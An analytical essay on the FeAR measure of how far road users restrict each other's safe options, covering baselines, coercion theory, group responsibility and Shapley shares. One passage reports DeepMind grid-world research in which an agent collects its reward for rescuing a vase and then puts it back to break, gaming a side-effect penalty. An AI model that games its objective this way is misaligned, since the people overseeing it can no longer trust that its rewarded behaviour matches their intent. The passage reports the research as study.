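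Axioms don't settle what counts as an option either. In *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments*, Pattanaik and Xu (2000) moved from finite lists to continuous sets, where each option is a bundle of goods in any quantities from zero up. They found that different sets of plausible axioms led to different kinds of measure.

### Impossible actions and terrible ones

FeAR treats both driving through a mountain and steering into the car alongside as infeasible, although a driver can do the second. This matters little while she still has safe actions, since she will presumably take one of them.

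The difference matters more when every movement available to her ends in a collision. Suppose a lorry is about to hit her from behind, with a barrier on her right and a cyclist on her left. Her feasible action-space remaining is zero, and on George and colleagues' reading she has no causal responsibility for being in a collision. That seems fair, but she can still steer towards the barrier or the cyclist, and most people would think that this choice matters a great deal. The count leaves this choice out because it excludes all collisions from the start.

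If options include everything a person is physically able to do, hardly anyone in traffic would ever lose one, since a person can nearly always walk or drive into whatever is in the way. George and colleagues therefore need a standard for which outcomes to exclude. They exclude collisions, and in a footnote they allow others to exclude near-collisions or breaches of traffic rules as well.

Suppose one driver moves out to stop another from overtaking across a solid white line. The blocked driver could have overtaken, but if illegal moves don't count as options, losing that one adds nothing to the score. This seems right for settling a complaint between the two drivers, but wrong for predicting what the blocked driver will do next.

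Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*, face a similar problem in assigning responsibility within organisations. In one of their examples, a warning leaves the human operator too little time to abort. An ordinary causal model lets the analyst set "the human aborts" to true, see that the bad outcome disappears, and conclude that the operator could have prevented it. Chakraborty and colleagues accept an alternative only if the agent could have carried it out step by step with the resources available, including time. This moves attention from the operator to whoever made the response time so short.

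Their model represents these limits as gates, conditions that must hold before an agent can take a step. Rules, norms and contracts are gates too, so the model removes forbidden steps just as it removes impossible ones. A clerk whose software requires a second signature can't release a payment without one, but a clerk bound only by a written policy still could. A gate can also depend on what the agent can observe. FeAR has no such condition, so a safe gap behind a pedestrian counts as an option even if the pedestrian doesn't know it is there.

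### Independence of agents

STIT logic, the logic of "seeing to it that", seems to rule out the idea that one agent can remove another's options. It represents time as a branching tree, with many possible futures at any moment. An agent's choices divide these futures into groups, one for each thing the agent might do. For example, an agent sees to it that a door is shut if the door is shut in every future in the group it chooses.

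Most versions add a condition called independence of agents, which is unrelated to Pattanaik and Xu's independence axiom. Whatever group each agent chooses, at least one future must belong to all the chosen groups. For two agents with choices C₁ and C₂, this means C₁ ∩ C₂ ≠ ∅. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) explains that no agent can therefore deprive the others of a choice they have.

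Two people stand on either side of a doorway wide enough for one. If "go through the doorway now" is a choice for each of them, the condition fails because there is no future in which both choose it. To satisfy the condition, a logician has to describe the choice as something like "step towards the doorway", which both can do, although they bump into each other if they both do it.

The Delft model describes actions in much the same way. On the grid, each agent can select any of its 17 moves, even one into a wall, whatever the others select. The simulation produces a result for every combination, including those that end in a crash. FeAR is therefore compatible with independence of agents. The actor takes away the safe result of a move, but the move can still be selected. The apparent contradiction comes from using "available" both for moves an agent can select and for moves it can make safely.

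The condition also applies only to choices made at the same moment. Once one person is standing in the doorway, the other may no longer be able to choose to go through it at the next moment, so STIT logic can represent restriction as the effect of an earlier action on later choices. FeAR treats a few seconds as a single moment, which makes the restriction look simultaneous. George and colleagues also point out that accounts of responsibility based on STIT logic give a yes-or-no answer, whereas FeAR gives a degree.

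### Threats and penalties

If options are single actions, a mugger's threat removes no options and only makes keeping the wallet worse. Many people find this hard to accept as an account of how muggers affect their victims' freedom.

Carter counts combinations of actions that a person can perform together or in sequence. Suppose the victim must decide whether to keep the wallet and whether to walk home afterwards. Without the mugger there are four combinations. If the mugger will break the leg of anyone who refuses, the victim can no longer keep the wallet and walk home, so three remain. A parking fine also leaves the driver able to park, but removes every combination of parking there and spending the same money on something else, which is a larger loss for someone with little money.

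On this account, a bluff removes no options. If a mugger would never have carried out his threat, his victim still had all four combinations, including keeping her wallet and staying unharmed, even though she handed over the wallet just as she would have to a real attacker. This follows from separating options from choices, since the bluffer changed what she chose by changing what she believed. As Robert Nozick argued, whether a proposal is a threat depends on a baseline, namely what the other person could otherwise have expected.

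FeAR also misses genuine threats, at least when they succeed. For example, a driver at a junction will lurch forward if a cyclist sets off. The cyclist sees this and stays put, so the driver never moves. The threat lies in what the driver would have done, but FeAR counts the cyclist's options with the driver's actual action, waiting, held fixed. Setting off therefore counts as safe, and if waiting is also the driver's baseline action, the driver scores zero.

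### One junction, five counts

Suppose a cyclist approaching a junction can make five movements: stop, turn left close to the kerb, turn left a little further out, go straight on, or ride up onto the pavement, which is safe but illegal. A driver who should have waited pulls out and blocks the way ahead. Going straight on would now mean riding into the car. To include value, suppose going straight on is worth six points to the cyclist, because it leads to work, and each other movement is worth one.

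| What counts as an option | Driver waits | Driver pulls out | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any movement the cyclist can physically begin | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Collision-free movements, as in FeAR | 5 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Collision-free and legal movements | 4 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Collision-free movements, with the two left turns as one | 4 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Collision-free movements, weighted by points | 10 | 4 | 0.60 |

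Independence of agents also requires the zero in the top row, because the cyclist can still choose to head straight on. The legal count and the merged count agree only by coincidence, since the legal count drops the pavement and the merged count drops a left turn. If the driver had blocked the way onto the pavement instead, the legal count would show no loss, while the merged count would still show a loss of a quarter.

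Suppose the driver waits, but would have pulled out if the cyclist had gone straight on, and the cyclist sees this and stops. The cyclist's count of collision-free movements stays at five, and FeAR is zero. An analyst who let the driver respond to each of the cyclist's movements would count only four.

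## Restricted compared with what? The choice of baseline

The driver who pulled out at the junction left the cyclist four safe movements, where waiting would have left five. Suppose the driver could also have swung across the two left turns as well as the way ahead, which would have left only two. Compared with that, pulling out doubled the cyclist's options. We can't tell from the scene alone which comparison to make, so the claim that the driver restricted the cyclist is incomplete until we specify what the driver would otherwise have done.

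### The move de rigueur

The Delft group measures restriction against a baseline action it calls the *move de rigueur*, roughly "the move that custom demands". In their 2023 paper, George and colleagues describe moves de rigueur as a set of default actions, one for each agent. The set must be consistent, meaning that no agents collide if they all take their baseline actions. They also want an agent that complies to bear no responsibility, so the FeAR formula gives compliance a score of zero.

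A baseline action can depend on where everyone is at the start, but not on what the others then do. In the continuous model, George and colleagues also let it depend on everyone's starting velocity. The 2023 paper calls the move de rigueur a mandate, which is a little misleading because agents in both papers are free to do something else. It is probably better understood as a zero point from which an action can depart in either direction.

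Consistency rules out collisions only when every agent takes its baseline action. FeAR returns one actor to its baseline action while the others keep doing what they did, so the baseline action may well cause a crash. In their 2026 paper on groups, George and colleagues relax the condition, saying only that "ideally" there would be no crashes if all complied. They use staying put as the baseline for every agent in every scenario, which is always consistent because agents that stand still can't run into each other.

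### The corridor under three norms

The first corridor example took staying put as the baseline for both agents. The 2023 paper repeats the example with two other norms. The first is that both agents should move one cell to the right, as in a lane where cars must not stop, and the second is that both should move two cells.

The further right agent 1 should go, the less room its baseline action leaves behind agent 2, so agent 2's baseline count falls from six to five to four across the three norms. Agent 1's baseline count rises from four to five to six because agent 2 should move out of its way. The moves that the agents actually leave each other are the same under all three norms.

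| Step | Moves left to the other agent | Norm: stay | Norm: one cell right | Norm: two cells right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 steps left | 7 | −0.17 | −0.40 | −0.75 |
| Agent 1 steps right | 5 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Agent 2 steps right | 5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Agent 2 steps left | 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Agent 1's step to the right is assertive under the first norm, because agent 1 should have stayed where it was and instead moved closer to agent 2. The step is neutral under the second norm and courteous under the third, because under the third agent 1 moved less than the two cells it should have.

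In every column, though, agent 1 gets a lower score for its effect on agent 2 when it steps left than when it steps right. The choice of baseline never reverses this order, although clipping can create ties, because for a fixed baseline count the score falls as the number of remaining moves rises. A robot that has to consider only one pedestrian could therefore pick its least restrictive action without any baseline. The baseline matters for deciding whether an action is a restriction and for comparing one neighbour's loss with another's, since each neighbour's loss has a different denominator.

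### Three people passing on a path

The 2025 paper tries the same exercise with accelerations. Agent 1 walks towards a pair, agents 2 and 3, coming the other way. George and colleagues generate the movements with the social force model, a simulation in which pedestrians steer as if a force pushed them away from other people and pulled them towards a lane or goal. They consider three ways of passing:

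- **Parting:** agents 2 and 3 split to let agent 1 through, and agent 1 slows down.
- **Holding course:** all three stay closer to their original speed and direction.
- **Keeping left:** the pair moves together to its left, and agent 1 swerves to its own left.

Each way of passing also serves as the norm for the other two.

| What they do | Norm: part | Norm: hold course | Norm: keep left |
|---|---|---|---|
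| Part | All zero | Courteous to each other | 1 is courteous to 2 and assertive to 3; 2 and 3 are assertive to 1 |
| Hold course | Assertive to each other | All zero | Same signs as above |
| Keep left | 1 is assertive to 2 and 3; 2 is courteous to 1, and 3 is assertive to 1 | Same signs as on the left | All zero |

The top row makes sense. If people normally hold their course, a pair that moves apart does agent 1 a favour. If they normally keep left, agent 2's step to the right takes up space that agent 1 could otherwise have used.

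The bottom row is stranger, because agent 1 counts as assertive towards agent 3 when it swerves left, even though agent 3 is not the nearer obstacle to the swerve. If agent 1 had gone straight on, as the other two norms require, it would have hit agent 2, which was moving left. The crash would have stopped agent 2 midway and left agent 3 more room, so agent 1 gets a positive score for not crashing into agent 2. George and colleagues report this without treating it as a fault, but it is hard to accept as a finding about responsibility. An analyst could exclude any comparison in which the baseline action itself causes a crash, though those cases would then have no score.

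### Five candidates at a zebra crossing

The following example, with invented counts, compares the possible baselines. A driver approaches a zebra crossing where a pedestrian is waiting. The law requires drivers to stop, but most drivers on this street only slow down. This driver also slows down, which leaves the pedestrian eight safe movements.

| Baseline | Safe movements it would leave | Score for slowing down |
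|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing (the car is not there) | 12 | 0.33 |
| Carrying on at the same speed | 5 | −0.60 |
| Slowing down, as most drivers do | 8 | 0 |
| Stopping at the line, as the law requires | 10 | 0.20 |
| Stopping well short, which is best for the pedestrian | 11 | 0.27 |

If *doing nothing* means being absent, the baseline requires no norm and applies in the same way to every driver. It shows how much the car's presence reduces the pedestrian's options, but a driver already on the road cannot choose to be absent.

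The *carrying on as before* baseline can be calculated from physics alone, which is why the 2025 paper uses it for most of its cases. However, it can be inconsistent. Two agents on a collision course will collide if both carry on at constant velocity, so in that scene the baseline fails the Delft group's own condition. The baseline also favours whoever is already moving fast. For example, the driver at the crossing gets −0.60, a large credit, for doing less than the law requires.

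*The usual action* is what other people plan around, and a researcher can learn it by watching the street. This baseline suits a robot that has to predict what people will do and fit in with them. In a simulation of eight pedestrians whose paths cross, George and colleagues use the social force model to estimate what people tend to do. They note that the model does not always avoid collisions, though it did in that simulation. But the usual action can be a bad habit, and on this street slowing down without stopping scores zero because everyone does it.

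*The lawful action* is public, and it is the relevant standard in a dispute between road users. It can also represent priority. At the 2023 paper's simulated intersection, a baseline of staying put gives all the cars equal priority, but the analyst can favour one road by using a baseline in which its cars move two cells while the others wait. However, the law usually permits a range of actions, and FeAR requires a single one. If the speed limit is 50 km/h and the baseline is to drive at 50, a driver who legally does 40 departs from the baseline and may score as assertive. One could use the most restrictive lawful action as the baseline so that nobody counts as assertive for obeying the law, but this would make many selfish actions look courteous. The law also provides little basis for choosing a baseline in places such as supermarket aisles, where it barely regulates how people move.

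If the baseline is *the action best for the other*, failures to help count as restrictions. The driver who could have swerved to give a trapped cyclist a way out would no longer score zero for driving on. But no action can be better for the other agent than this baseline, so no action counts as courteous, and anything less than maximal accommodation counts as a restriction. There is also usually no single action that is best for everyone else. An early stop is best for the pedestrian, while a driver close behind would much prefer that the car kept moving.

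George and colleagues hope to avoid the choice by designing baseline actions that fit the law, people's quick intuitive reactions and the fail-safe behaviour of automated vehicles. For example, they consider a baseline of driving through an intersection inappropriate for drivers who are trained to stop there. This aim is reasonable where the candidate baselines already coincide, but they differ at the zebra crossing, and the best choice probably depends on what the score is for.

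### Doing nothing, once or at every step

AI researchers have studied the "doing nothing" baseline closely while looking for ways to stop an agent from damaging things that its task doesn't mention. A common method is to subtract a penalty for side effects from the agent's reward, which also requires a baseline. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compared several baselines in small grid-world simulations.

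The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. In one simulation, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break when it falls off the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an unbroken vase counts as a side effect. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt so that it breaks, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

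The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the current state. The rescued vase is now part of that starting point, so the agent has no reason to put it back. But any harm the agent has already set in motion is also part of it. Suppose a robot props open a door, and the draught will soon knock over a vase. At the next step, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to shut it.

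FeAR is also stepwise, because each time window begins from the positions that the agents have reached. The driver who has already closed up behind another car scores zero for then holding a steady speed, much like the robot with the door. Comparing the whole journey with one in which the driver never closed up would account for that earlier move, but it would require simulating everyone's reactions along the way and could reintroduce offsetting.

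Later work on side effects still uses baselines, but does not always use inaction as the baseline. In 2020, Alexander Turner and colleagues used the one-step comparison in a richer simulated environment. That year, Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable. They used a baseline policy, a default course of action that need not be inaction, to exclude tasks that would not have been achievable anyway. More recent work on assistants and bystanders uses a reference policy for a similar purpose. Someone still has to specify these defaults, just as someone has to specify the move de rigueur.

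### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

For cars, a detailed set of prescribed actions already exists. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, turns the legal idea of a duty of care into formulas. It prescribes a "proper response" for each vehicle in a dangerous situation. The model is meant to ensure safety that engineers can verify, provided every vehicle follows these responses. Under RSS, whoever departed from the proper response is responsible for a collision.

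Its best-known rule sets a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. Let the rear car travel at speed v and the front car at speed w. The rule assumes the worst. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. The rear driver takes a response time t to react, accelerates at a rate a until then, and afterwards brakes only gently, at a rate b. The safe gap is:

gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

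If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The first three terms give the rear car's stopping distance, and the last term gives the front car's. With both cars at 20 metres per second, t = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25, or 56.5 metres. A rear driver who is closer than that must react within the response time and then brake at rate b or harder until the gap is safe again. The front driver must not brake harder than B.

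George and colleagues suggest using the proper response as the baseline action in FeAR. For the driver who follows too closely, the baseline would then be to brake. If braking would leave the car in front eight safe movements and holding speed leaves it five, the driver scores 0.38. A baseline that depends on the starting positions can thus recover some of what FeAR loses by ignoring history, but not all of it. Even hard braking opens only a small gap within a few seconds, and any restriction that remains lowers both counts, so FeAR doesn't attribute it to the driver.

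The combination would also treat departures from the rule differently. George and colleagues object that RSS can hold a driver responsible for departing from the proper response even if the departure helped someone. For example, a driver who should brake in lane might steer onto the hard shoulder because a lorry behind can't stop in time. If this raises the lorry's safe movements from three to six and lowers those of a cyclist on the shoulder from eight to six, FeAR gives the driver a value of −1 towards the lorry, for the help, and a separate value of 0.25 towards the cyclist, for the restriction.

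The contrast may be less sharp than they suggest, since RSS itself requires drivers to avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another. RSS also offers a guarantee that FeAR does not. That guarantee depends on everyone following the same responses, so a driver who departs from them to be kind can surprise someone relying on them.

In 2023 George and colleagues also objected that, in traffic with both human and automated drivers, some people won't know the proper response or won't be able to carry it out. This is true, but their own analysis assumes that all agents know their baseline actions. A human driver who has never heard of the 56.5 metres would get the same positive score as one who knew of it and ignored it.

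### Threats, offers and what is normal

Philosophers of coercion have also long faced the choice between what usually happens and what ought to happen. Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) distinguishes threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The proposal is a threat if it would make the recipient worse off than they would be in that course of events, and otherwise an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that all three adjectives are ambiguous. For example, "expected" can mean what people predict or what they may rightly demand. Kiener's *Coercion* calls the first reading the statistical baseline and the second the moral baseline.

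The two baselines give different results in Nozick's best-known example. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day he says that he will not beat him tomorrow if and only if the slave now does a certain thing. This is an offer by the statistical baseline, because the slave can expect a beating anyway, but a threat by the moral baseline, because nobody should be beating him at all. The same proposal changes from an offer to a threat, much as agent 1's step to the right changed from assertive to courteous in the corridor.

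Nozick settles such conflicts by asking which of the two baselines the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so he faces a threat. The recipient doesn't always prefer the moral baseline. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts Nozick's case of a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and now demands some disagreeable task as well. We may suppose that the supplier morally shouldn't supply the drug at all. But the addict prefers the usual sale, so Nozick calls the new demand a threat.

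Applied to FeAR, Nozick's rule would set the baseline at whichever of the usual and the required action leaves the affected agent more options. At the zebra crossing that action is stopping, so the driver scores 0.20. The rule is attractive for two people, because an actor can't use a bad custom as an excuse when the law is better, or a bad law when the custom is kinder. It works less well with a third person. The baseline for the pedestrian would be that the car stops, but for a driver close behind it would be that the car only slows. A single action would then need a different baseline for each person affected, and those baselines would not form one consistent set.

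Other philosophers criticized each part of Nozick's account. Harry Frankfurt, whose objection appears in a handout titled *Coercion* (2026), thought the normal course of events too unstable to serve as a baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet he is only making a poorer offer. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should count only when the two baselines diverge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if preferences always decided the matter, cutting off electricity to people who don't pay for it would be coercive, since they would prefer to have it free. Using "the action best for the other" as the baseline has the same problem.

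Alan Wertheimer used the moral baseline throughout. On his account, a proposal is a threat if it would make someone worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights. This works well for the slave case but not for the police. As Kiener notes, "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems coercive even when the officer has the right to say it. FeAR with a lawful baseline has the same problem, because a police car that blocks a road when it is supposed to scores zero, even though it has taken options away from the drivers behind it.

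David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) makes a deeper objection to moral baselines. Coercion is wrong, at least at first sight, because it undermines freedom, so we can't explain what coercion is by saying that it is wrong. Zimmerman asks instead what the recipient's situation would be if the proposer were not interfering. Suppose an employer on an island prevents everyone from building a boat and leaving, then offers a destitute person a job for a pittance. The job is an improvement on destitution but not on being able to leave, so Zimmerman calls the offer coercive. His baseline takes account of the employer's earlier actions, which FeAR's starting state leaves out.

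### If the norm is unfair

If a town required pedestrians to give way to cars everywhere, even at crossings, a driver who never slowed down would be taking the baseline action and would score zero, even though the pedestrian at the kerb might have only two safe movements left. A pedestrian who stepped out and made a driver brake would probably count as assertive. A driver who stopped to let someone cross would count as courteous, although pedestrians elsewhere can expect drivers to stop.

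The self-term does not reveal this, because it also uses compliance as its standard. If everyone complies, the pedestrian scores 1, which on the 2023 paper's interpretation means having as much freedom as the norms can allow. That is accurate, but here the norms allow the pedestrian only two movements.

The obvious repair is to use a fair norm as the baseline, but this raises the problem Zimmerman identified. George and colleagues present causal responsibility as something we can establish first and then use when we consider blame. If the baseline already contains a judgement about what the driver ought to have done, a positive score partly repeats that judgement. Kiener reports that critics call moralised accounts of coercion circular on similar grounds. The charge seems less serious here than it first looks, because the number of movements each action leaves open is a fact about the scene,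 or at least about the model of it, whatever anyone thinks is fair. The norm only determines which two numbers to compare. The circularity becomes a real problem if someone cites the score as independent evidence that the driver broke a fair norm.

A defender of FeAR can also reply that it makes the norm explicit. An analyst must state the baseline before calculating anything, so anyone who disputes it can recalculate with another. If stopping would have left the pedestrian ten movements, the driver who scores zero under the town's rule scores (10 − 2)/10, or 0.8, under a rule that drivers must stop. The two sides can then see that they disagree about the rule and not about what the car did. Measures that seem to need no norm often contain one that is harder to see. A constant-velocity baseline, for example, favours people who are already moving fast.

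This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle whether 0 or 0.8 is the right score. George and colleagues call the design of acceptable baseline actions an open challenge that needs a participatory approach involving several fields. They also mention norm synthesis, in which a computer searches for rules that keep agents out of conflict. But the town's rule already does that by making pedestrians wait, so freedom from conflict can't be the test of fairness. Participation is more promising if the pedestrians get a say, but the reply leaves open how much of a say they should have and what to do if the drivers outvote them.

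It also leaves open who is responsible for a restriction that the norm itself produces. Every driver complies and scores zero, and the council that made the rule has no score because it is not an agent in the scene. A table of scores also doesn't show which norm was used to calculate them. Printing the raw counts beside the scores would at least show that the pedestrian had two movements left.

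## When several agents restrict one

Suppose a cyclist is standing in the corner of a yard when two vans reverse towards that corner. Either van alone would sweep across all the ground the cyclist can reach, so the cyclist has no feasible action. If both drivers had waited, which is their baseline action, the cyclist would have had five feasible actions. Yet each driver has a FeAR score of zero, because if only one of them had waited, the cyclist would still have had no feasible action.

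This is overdetermination, in which each of several agents is enough to cause an effect. The Delft group's principle is that agents should not be responsible for what they could not have avoided. By that principle, neither driver is responsible here, although together they could easily have left the cyclist some room.

### Returning a group to its baseline

In their 2026 paper, George and colleagues deal with this by changing several actions at once. Take a group of actors G and an affected agent j. As before, n is the number of feasible moves that j actually has. Let n_G be the number j would have if every member of G took its baseline action while everyone outside G did what they actually did. Then:

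FeAR(G→j) = (n_G − n) / (n_G + ε)

For the two vans, this is (5 − 0)/5 = 1. The formula is the same as for an individual, but without clipping, so a group that increases someone's available moves from four to twelve scores −2 instead of −1.

George and colleagues use the term "causal responsibility gap" for cases where a group is causally responsible but none of its members is individually. The aim is to find the smallest groups that make a difference, because holding everyone in the scene responsible would close the gap but usually include people who had nothing to do with the restriction.

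### Solo, coupled and mediated influence

Suppose a pedestrian would have five feasible movements if actors A and B both waited. The scores depend on how much the movements A blocks overlap with those B blocks.

| What A and B block | FeAR of A | FeAR of B | FeAR of A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both block the same two movements | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| A blocks two, B blocks one of the same two | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
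| A blocks two, B blocks two others | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

In the middle row, the pedestrian has three movements left. If A waits, B still blocks one of the other two, so the pedestrian has four and A scores (4 − 3)/4. If B waits, A still blocks both, so B scores zero. If A and B both wait, the pedestrian has all five.

George and colleagues distinguish three basic kinds of assertive influence:

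- **Solo influence:** the actor's individual FeAR is positive. A has it in the middle row, and both actors have it in the bottom row.
- **Coupled influence:** every member of a group has an individual FeAR of zero, but the group's FeAR is positive. A and B have it in the top row.
- **Mediated influence:** the actor's individual FeAR is zero, but adding the actor to some other group with a positive FeAR raises that group's score. B has it in the middle row, because adding B to A raises the score from 0.25 to 0.40.

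A group can also have mediated coupled influence, where its members together add something to another group's score although no single member does.

"Mediated" is a slightly unfortunate name, since it usually describes an effect that passes through something else, and B's influence doesn't pass through A. B is in the pedestrian's way whether or not A is there, and A only hides this by being in the same place.

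All of these kinds of influence can occur together, as in George and colleagues' simulation of three agents moving towards each other. Agents 1 and 2 have solo influence on each other, agent 3 has influence on agent 2 mediated by agent 1, and agents 1 and 2 have coupled influence on agent 3.

The definition of coupled influence is slightly too broad. If we add a third person, on the far side of the street, to A and B in the top row, each of the three scores zero individually and the group still scores 0.40, so the definition also covers the bystander. The procedure for ranking actors avoids this by testing small groups before large ones.

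### Dividing a joint restriction

A group score doesn't determine how much of the restriction to attribute to each member. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's earnings. Here, one returns the actors to their baseline actions one at a time, notes how much each return raises the group's FeAR, and averages each actor's increases over every possible order.

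Two actors can return in only two orders. When both block the same two movements, the first to return adds nothing and the second adds 0.4, so each has a share of 0.2. In the middle row, if A returns first, A adds 0.25 and B adds the remaining 0.15. If B returns first, B adds nothing and A adds 0.4. A's share is therefore (0.25 + 0.4)/2 = 0.325, and B's is (0.15 + 0)/2 = 0.075. In the bottom row, each actor has a share of 0.4.

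The shares always add up to the score of the whole group, unlike the individual scores, which add up to 1.33 in the bottom row. Two actors who contribute equally to every group get equal shares, and an actor who never adds anything gets a share of zero.

However, A's share of 0.325 is slightly higher than the 0.3 one might expect. A blocks one movement alone and one jointly with B, so applying the Shapley value to the number of movements gives A one and a half of the five movements (0.3) and B half a movement (0.1). FeAR gives A a little more because it divides by a different total for each group: four when A returns alone, and five when both return.

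An agent's share also shrinks as more agents contribute to the restriction. A van that fills the corner alone has a share of 1. Each driver's share falls to a half with two vans and a third with three, although none of them is driving differently. George and colleagues suggest using Shapley values to distribute penalties. That would work for dividing a fixed bill, but as a deterrent it would encourage people to restrict others in groups, because each would receive a smaller penalty.

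### Sorting actors into tiers

George and colleagues also propose a ranking procedure that sorts actors into tiers. For one affected agent, it works as follows:

1. Set aside every courteous actor.
2. Return the remaining actors to their baseline actions singly, then in pairs, then in threes, and so on. Whenever a group raises FeAR, put its members in the first tier and drop them from the search.
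3. Keep everyone in the first tier at their baseline actions and search the remaining actors in the same way. Those who now raise FeAR form the second tier.
4. Continue until a search finds nobody.

If A and B block the same two movements, they share the first tier. If B blocks only one of the movements A blocks, A is in the first tier and B is in the second. George and colleagues analyze a scene with seven agents, in which agent 1 is the affected agent. They find agent 6 (solo) and the pair 2 and 3 (coupled) in the first tier. Agent 4 is in the second, and the pair 5 and 7 is in the third because neither adds anything without the other.

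The tiers record how many other actors must be moved before an actor's influence shows, not how large that influence is. Suppose A blocks five movements, B blocks four of those five, and C blocks one that nobody else blocks. C is in the first tier and B in the second, although B blocks four movements and C only one.

Computing Shapley shares requires a count for every possible group, including the empty one where nobody returns. Seven actors require 128 counts, and twenty require over a million. The tiering procedure often takes less computation because it drops actors as it finds them. But its last search always tests every group of the remaining actors, so it saves no computation when nobody restricts the affected agent.

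The shortcuts can also put agents in equivalent positions into different tiers, depending on the order of the search. Suppose A and B jointly block one movement, while A and C jointly block another, so B and C are in the same position. If the search drops A and B as soon as it finds them, as the published steps suggest, C ends up in the second tier. If it had tested A and C first, B would have ended up there instead.

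Setting courteous actors aside can cause a more serious problem. Suppose actor D moves off, which opens one movement that D would have blocked by waiting. D and E also each block the same two other movements, and three more are open whatever they do. The affected agent has four movements. If D had waited, it would have had three, so D scores −0.33. If E had waited, it would still have had four, so E scores zero. If both had waited, it would have had five, so the pair scores 0.2. The procedure sets D aside in the first step, and E alone makes no difference, so every tier is empty even though the pair is assertive. The procedure was meant to prevent this kind of gap. The Shapley shares do better here, with about 0.27 for E and −0.07 for D.

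### What the simulations found

The evidence on group FeAR comes from grid-world simulations whose agents neither learn nor react to each other. In the most detailed scene, a robot crosses the paths of seven pedestrians and collides with four of them. The robot is assertive towards only three pedestrians by individual FeAR, but towards all seven by group FeAR. Its individual FeAR is zero towards two of the four pedestrians it hits, and in both cases another pedestrian blocks the same movements that the robot does.

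The difference also appears for pedestrians. Two pedestrians had no assertive actor by individual FeAR, although a pair of actors restricted each of them. For another pedestrian, the number of assertive actors rose from one to four.

George and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of actors in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in opposite orders. Between individual FeAR and the tiers, tau ranged from 0.42 to 1.00 for the six affected agents for which they could compute it. Between the tiers and the Shapley ranks it ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 across all eight. (The paper's text describes these last values as less than 0.9, a misprint for "greater than".)

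Tiers and Shapley ranks agree closely, partly because both come from the same group scores. This agreement suggests that tiers, which take less computation, are a reasonable substitute for Shapley ranks in this scene. It is not evidence that either ranking matches what people would say about who was in the way.

George and colleagues then ran three scenarios with partly random behaviour, each with eight agents and 250 cases. In *Aggressive*, agents started in random places and crossed an intersection aggressively. In *Directed*, they started on the left, crossed gently to the right and then slowed down. In *Random*, they started in the same places as in *Directed* but moved in any direction. Using groups increased the number of assertive actors most in *Aggressive* and least in *Random*. The increase was smaller when the affected agent was further from the others.

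More overlap plausibly occurs when agents are close together and moving fast. But the comparison can't separate the two effects, because *Aggressive* differs from the other scenarios in both starting positions and movements. George and colleagues also suggest that the spread of tau values could indicate emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that no individual agent shows, though they concede that this is unlikely among agents that don't interact.

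### Overdetermined outcomes

Formal work on responsibility for outcomes has dealt with overdetermination for longer. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl discuss two fires advancing on a house. If fire A burns the house down before fire B reaches it, most people would call fire A the cause. The ordinary "but-for" test fails here because, even without fire A, fire B would have destroyed the house.

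Their solution is to ask whether the outcome depends on the event under some contingency, even if it doesn't depend on it as things stand. They describe a situation by variables and equations. For example, a forest burns if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. A set of events is then an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The events and the outcome both happened.
- Under some permitted contingency, changing the events would have prevented the outcome.
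- No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Much of the later debate is about which contingencies to permit. The original definition lets an analyst suppose that other things had gone differently, provided that the events would still have been enough for the outcome. If we suppose there was no lightning, the fire depends on the match. By the same reasoning, it also depends on the lightning, so each is a cause.

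*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) is stricter, and lets an analyst hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Lightning did strike, so the forest would have burned without the match, and the match alone is not a cause. But removing both the match and the lightning would have prevented the fire, so the pair is a cause and the match is *part* of a cause.

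This closely resembles coupled influence, where no single actor makes a difference alone, but the smallest group that does is jointly responsible. If the outcome is that the cyclist has no safe move, each van is a cause under the original definition and part of a cause under the modified one.

The theories give different results when one potential cause takes effect before another. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so only Suzy's throw is a cause. FeAR doesn't take this order into account. If one van would have hit the cyclist a second before the other, the two drivers still have coupled influence. That seems right for options, since a movement that avoids the first van but not the second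 isn't safe. But ignoring the order would be a serious omission in an account of who caused a crash.

The verdict on Billy requires a variable for whether his rock hits. In a simpler model with only the two throws and the bottle, the original definition counts both throws as causes. Halpern and Pearl accept that causal claims are relative to a model, and think it useful that people then have to argue about which model is better. In this respect, the choice of variables is like the choice of baseline in FeAR.

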